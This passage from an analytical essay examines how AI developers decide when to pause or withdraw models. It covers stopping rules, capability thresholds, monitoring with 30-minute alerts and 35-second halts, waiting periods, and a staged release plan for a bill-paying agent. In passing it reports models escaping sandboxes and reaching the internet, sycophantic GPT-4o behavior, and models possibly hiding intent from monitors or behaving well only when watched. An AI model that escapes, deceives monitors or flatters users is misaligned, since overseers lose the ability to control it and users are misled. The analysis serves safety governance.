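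Whether the acceleration continues matters even more. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why doubling the pace of AI progress implies a much larger effect on researchers' productivity. Progress comes from computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing for experiments doesn't grow faster, labor has to become four to nine times as productive, the square of two to three.

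Good ideas also get harder to find, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. The speed-up could therefore fade, or it could compound as better models do more of the research. If the gap between large advances starts at six months and shrinks by 20 percent each time, the first three gaps would be 6, 4.8 and 3.8 months. A repair that takes four months would be finished before the next advance in the first two gaps but not in the third.

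Repairs have taken anywhere from days to more than a year. OpenAI replaced the flattering GPT-4o within about five days, and Anthropic had Fable 5 back with a new classifier in under three weeks. In another case, OpenAI saw the first signs of trouble in late May and resumed training with the internet blocked on October 1, about four months later. The update that improved how ChatGPT responded to people in crisis came almost 17 months after GPT-4o's launch. If AI progress doubled in pace, a five-day repair would still be fast enough, and a 17-month repair was already too slow. The faster pace would matter for problems that take roughly six months to a year to fix, because they could no longer be fixed in time.

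Noticing problems may be getting slower too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities they track are also getting harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR didn't publish this view until November. Relying on public use would have been even slower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump, and that the acceleration is clear only once the unreleased ones are included.

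### What should change a reader's mind

The most useful test of the continuity assumption would be to apply a safeguard developed on one model, unchanged, to a much stronger successor and measure how well it works. If developers published such results for several generations and the safeguards kept working, a skeptic should become more willing to rely on lessons from deployment. It would also help if developers usually forecast new failures correctly before each release, or if auditors could reliably find hidden aims that other researchers had deliberately trained into a more capable model.

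Supporters of iterative deployment should lose confidence in it if the same failures return after each repair, or if developers keep learning of new failures from the people harmed by them. It would also be a bad sign if repairs took longer and longer, particularly while the time between large advances shrank, or if there were clear evidence that a model had behaved well only because of signs that it was being monitored.

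Years of safe deployment are some evidence that more capable models will also be safe, but weaker evidence than they seem. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to survive most systems until one is powerful enough to defeat humanity, so a year without disaster fits their view almost as well as OpenAI's. Tests that try to catch a model concealing something distinguish the two views better, and researchers can run them before such a system exists.

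## Who decides when to stop, and can the rule be set in advance?

The developer usually decides when to stop, although it profits from continuing. It can set the rule in advance, as OpenAI did in 2026 for its own research. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about a model is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Companies' rules for products already in public use are much vaguer, and the companies can rewrite them.

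### Who gains and who pays

In the earlier two-period example, a system earned 10 per period but had a 10 percent chance of causing 120 in harm, so releasing it for one period was worth −2 to society. Suppose the developer keeps the whole gain but pays for only a tenth of any harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. The same release is then worth 10 − 0.1 × 12 = 8.8 to the developer.

The decision to withdraw the system has the same problem. Once everyone knows that the system is harmful, each further period of use costs society 110. A developer that pays for a tenth of the harm loses 2 per period by leaving the system running, so it will withdraw it. If it pays for only a twentieth, it still makes 4 per period.

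Lawsuits can raise the developer's share of the losses, but plaintiffs have to prove what happened, and the developer holds most of the records. Fear of scandal also helps when people can trace a harm to a product, but it does little about a gradual loss of entry-level jobs, which is hard to trace to any one product.

### Testing on people who never agreed

In *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (The Hill, 2023), the philosopher Moti Mizrahi compared iterative deployment with selling an untested drug. He imagined a drug company urging people to take a drug with known safety problems so they could get a feel for the future. Nobody would take this seriously, he argued, because drug companies must first test their products on volunteers who have given informed consent. He wanted AI companies to run similar trials and to bear the burden of proving that their products are safe.

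The comparison with drug trials is convincing about consent. People who used the flattering version of GPT-4o didn't know that OpenAI had changed the model, so they couldn't have agreed to the change. But drug trials also miss many effects, and a trial with a few thousand volunteers could not show how chatbots affect hiring. Users also can't consent for everyone else. A patient who takes a pill mostly risks their own health, but the victim of an AI-written fraud may never have used a chatbot.

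Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, accepts that some effects appear only in use, which makes introducing a new technology an experiment on society. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he gives 16 conditions for running such an experiment responsibly. It should be run only if there is no other reasonable way to get the knowledge. The people in charge should monitor the results, contain the risks, expand the experiment deliberately, and be able and willing to stop it. Those affected should know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to leave. A democratically legitimate body should approve it. Vulnerable people should be excluded or given extra protection, and any harm should be reversible or, if it isn't, compensated.

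A hosted chatbot released in stages can do fairly well on monitoring and containment. It does badly on approval, and opting out is harder than it looks, because a student who gives up chatbots still has to compete with classmates who use them. Few technologies have met all 16 conditions, so the list is more useful for finding what a release lacks than as grounds for forbidding it.

### Does an early release speed up the race?

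A release also changes what competitors do. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, argue in *Decoding Intentions* (2023) that the release of ChatGPT pushed other companies to hurry. They point to Google, which created a faster route through its internal reviews. Anthropic had held back its own chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similar. The study, which is about how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable, treats this delay as a costly signal, meaning one that people can believe because the sender gives something up. But Anthropic's restraint could not prevent the rush, since OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway.

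Developers reply that secrecy would leave the public unprepared. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said people should start using AI agents early "to get a feel for what the world is going to be like", according to The Hill.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay that does not come from a developer, makes a stronger version of this argument. If a company withholds a model from the public but uses it to build the next one, its private systems get further ahead of what outsiders understand. Sharing the model with a few partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, loses most of the benefit of a public release. The essay tentatively advises against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. It accepts that a delay probably reduces short-term misuse and that a public release helps rivals' AI research.

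The arguments about racing and secrecy both imply that a stopping rule should cover a company's internal work, so they are less opposed than they seem. If a company stops only public releases, it loses some of what it would have learned from them, while the race continues inside its laboratories.

### Capability thresholds

OpenAI requires safeguards during development for any model that meets its highest threshold, "Critical", whether or not it plans to release the model. In August 2026, the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached this level for hacking, so it halted any Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls. This may have been the first time a leading developer slowed development of one of its own models over hacking risk, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

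OpenAI treated Astra as having crossed its threshold because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous, even without proof that it was. This is sensible, because testers may not find everything a model can do. But the threshold is described in words, and OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed it by a "holistic judgment" of the evidence, so two honest people could disagree about the same test results.

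OpenAI's rules for models already in use are weaker. When the company accepts a model's remaining risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. If OpenAI finds that the reasons no longer hold, its *Frontier Governance Framework* calls for a new assessment and, where EU law applies, an updated report. The recorded conditions could work much like the triggers in an environmental plan, but the framework names no condition that would require OpenAI to restrict or withdraw the model.

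Anthropic's 2023 policy made a firmer promise, to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. The company withdrew that promise in February 2026. According to The Next Web, it argued that the world ends up less safe if one company stops while its rivals continue. This may be true, and it is better to withdraw a promise openly than to break it quietly. But if every company reasons this way, none of them will stop. The episode also shows that a pledge does little to constrain a company that can cancel it once the drawbacks become clear.

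Outsiders can check some of what Anthropic does now. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk from automated AI research and got answers to more than two dozen questions. However, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relies substantially on non-public evidence. METR also had no power to act on its later doubts about Anthropic's mid-July models.

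The companies have since asked for help with stopping. In June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by continuing, whatever the others do. In July Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had since signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

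Still, OpenAI's pauses in August and September suggest that a company can stop alone for a few weeks to fix a specific problem. A pause with no obvious end would be much harder to keep up alone. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued in August that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

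After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI adopted a stopping rule that comes closer to a real trigger. The rule covers training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. If they find that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams should pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

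At OpenAI, the work should stop if nobody reaches a conclusion. The delta smelt plan had the opposite default, so its experts could prevent a stop by deciding not to meet, and its managers could do so by refusing to act.

OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects a problem, so a model might run for about an hour before anyone stopped it. An agent that acts every two seconds could take 1,800 actions in that time.

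OpenAI has since made stopping faster. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself fails. In November OpenAI set out a rule that stops work without a human decision when monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

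A stopping rule works only if the monitors detect the behavior that should trigger it. OpenAI has acknowledged that monitoring a model's reasoning does not eliminate all misbehavior and can lead the model to hide its intent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI's own staff also judge the alerts. If they ignored one, outsiders would probably learn of it only from an employee, which is a good reason for the stronger whistleblower protections that METR recommends.

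OpenAI wants to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of AI ability brings complications that make them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

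Safety cases would work well as a basis for stopping rules, because a developer can set the rule to stop if any assumption in the argument proves false. The September 20 escape, for example, disproved an assumption in OpenAI's safety argument, and the company stopped the run.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

Stopping rules also have to work for products that keep changing. A company that sells AI medical software would normally need new permission from the FDA for a significant update. A December 2022 change in the law lets the company ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the risks. If the FDA agrees, the company can make those changes without applying again.

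Suppose a program finds 90 percent of strokes on brain scans. Its plan might let the company retrain it on scans from more hospitals, as long as each new version still finds at least 90 percent of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. A version that finds 88 percent can't be released. The company has to apply again if it wants the program to look for tumors too.

The FDA has authorized devices with such plans, so the system is already in use. It resembles the NEPA Task Force's advice to study possible later changes at the start, but it also requires an outside agency to agree to the tests beforehand, which is an important addition. A general-purpose chatbot is much harder to cover because nobody can list all its uses, but a regulator could still approve tests for a few known dangers. If a plan for GPT-4o had included a test for flattery, a bad result would have barred OpenAI from releasing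 the April 2025 update, however much users in the trial liked it.

### What the law adds

European and California rules add duties to monitor and report, but neither sets a level of harm at which a company must withdraw a model. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to monitor their riskiest models after release and to report serious incidents, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within ten for a death. Under these duties, OpenAI decides at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models, and it may well have released a successor by then.

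California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives a company's own promises some legal force, but the company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

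### Waiting before internal use

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for their own AI research. The wait would slow the loop in which each model helps build the next. Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out how a legal version might operate. During training, a developer saves versions of the model called checkpoints. It would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights, which starts the clock. Until the time was up, staff could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait might begin at 10 days and rise to 90, since problems with long tasks or groups of agents take longer to find. Training could continue meanwhile. In an emergency, the auditor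 could release one named checkpoint early, for instance to counter a harmful model that was already loose.

This rule is easy to check, because an auditor only has to compare fingerprints and dates. But it would slow AI progress by less than the year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing might gain. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because research continues during the wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

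The proposal looks better as a way to guarantee time for testing. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR had OpenAI's o1-preview for six days before its evaluations ended in 2024, and an early version of GPT-4.5 for seven days in 2025. Sixty days would be a great improvement. The rule would still need a condition for bad results. If testers found on day 59 that a model could evade its monitors, a waiting period alone would let the company start using it two days later.

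### A ceiling on capability

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a starting point for shared standards. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They argue that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

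Their suggested measure is perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed a few days earlier. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from huge amounts of writing. A lower score means better predictions. The model's loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to each word that actually came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a loss of 2.08 and a perplexity of 8.

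Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the idea and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures, but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, gives the details. Loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterward, in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on capability to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

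Companies could also game the measure by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A limit on pretraining would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models with unintended aims. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives some indication of how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. It found that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. In the earlier example, the repair took eight months and the next large advance came after six. At 52 percent of that speed, the advance would come after 11.5 months, when the repair was already finished,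 and at 75 percent it would come after eight, just as the repair was finished. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, and companies facing a limit would put more effort into methods it did not restrict.

A flawed measure can still be useful alongside others, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one. Kaplan would add the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These three are closer to the danger but harder to measure.

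The proposal is so far only a reasonable invitation to write a stopping rule, and its larger gaps are in the parts other than the measure. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that it doesn't give the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a consequence for breaking the rules.

### A plan for a bill-paying agent

Suppose a company wants to release an agent that reads a household's email, pays its bills and disputes wrong charges. The company hosts the agent, and most of the harm it could do grows with the number of households using it. The following plan, with invented numbers, shows how the company could combine assessment and staged release.

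Before the release, the company simulates old requests and hires outsiders to plant fake invoices in test inboxes. It forecasts 20 wrong payments per 100,000 tasks and measures how often similar households make the same mistakes without the agent. A consumer agency and the public comment on a draft. Because a bank may not be able to recover a payment, the agent must wait 24 hours before sending one and can't send more than $500.

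The first stage admits 5,000 volunteer households for eight weeks. At ten tasks a week each, they produce 50,000 tasks a week, so the forecast implies about ten wrong payments weekly. The company agrees to these triggers:

| What the monitor looks for | Level | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments | 20 in a week | Let the agent draft payments but not send them |
| The agent exceeds its permissions | One confirmed case | Suspend it for everyone |
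| A serious security alert | Not cleared in 30 minutes | Stop the tasks involved |
| Complaints from people who don't use the agent | 10 in a week | Admit no more households |
| Missing activity records | One hour | Stop the agent until recording resumes |

If the forecast is right and errors occur independently, the trigger for wrong payments has about a 0.3 percent chance of a false alarm in any week, or 3 percent over the whole stage. If the true rate is twice the forecast, the trigger has a 53 percent chance of catching it in the first week and a 90 percent chance within three. A lower trigger would catch problems sooner but would interrupt the service more often when nothing is wrong.

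An independent monitor counts the errors, receives the complaints and can order any of these steps. The consumer agency chooses the monitor, and the company pays the whole fee in advance so that it can't cut the budget after bad news. Many drug trials have a similar committee, which sees the results before the company does and can recommend stopping the trial. This monitor would have more power, because the company could restart the agent only with the monitor's consent or after an appeal to the agency.

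The company also practices withdrawing the agent before any household joins. It cuts off the agent in the middle of test tasks, cancels pending payments, and checks that each test household gets a list of unpaid bills and due dates. This is meant to keep families from losing their electricity when the company stops the agent for safety.

Suppose the monitor counts 23 wrong payments in the third week. The company switches off payments that afternoon, and its engineers discover that the agent misreads bills that show a credit. The agency has already approved retraining on new kinds of bills, so the company can install the retrained version once it passes the agreed tests. The company would need to file a new application to give the agent access to savings accounts.

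If the agent completes all 400,000 tasks without exceeding its permissions, the true rate of violations could still be as high as about 1 in 133,000, by the rule of three. At that rate, a national service handling 10 million tasks a week would have about 75 violations a week. The next stage should therefore admit perhaps 50,000 households, with the triggers adjusted for the larger number of tasks.

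Most parts of this plan exist somewhere, but not together:

| Part of the plan | In practice in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Forecasts that someone later checks | Partly; OpenAI has done this for 20 kinds of misbehavior |
| Data on errors without the AI system | Yes for driverless cars, seldom for general-purpose AI |
| A small first stage | Yes, though the developer chooses the users |
| Numerical triggers after release | In some environmental plans; leading AI developers' public commitments are much vaguer |
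| Changes approved in advance | Yes for AI medical devices |
| An outside monitor that can stop the system | Not for frontier models; METR reviews some companies' work with their consent |
| A tested means of withdrawal | Partly; OpenAI can stop research models within seconds, and Anthropic's recall of Fable 5 worked without having been part of a release plan |

The outside monitor is the hardest part to get, because a company has to give up a decision it now controls. It could do so voluntarily, by signing a contract that lets the monitor enforce the triggers and that the company can't cancel during a stage. A government could also require such a contract before a company releases agents that handle other people's money.
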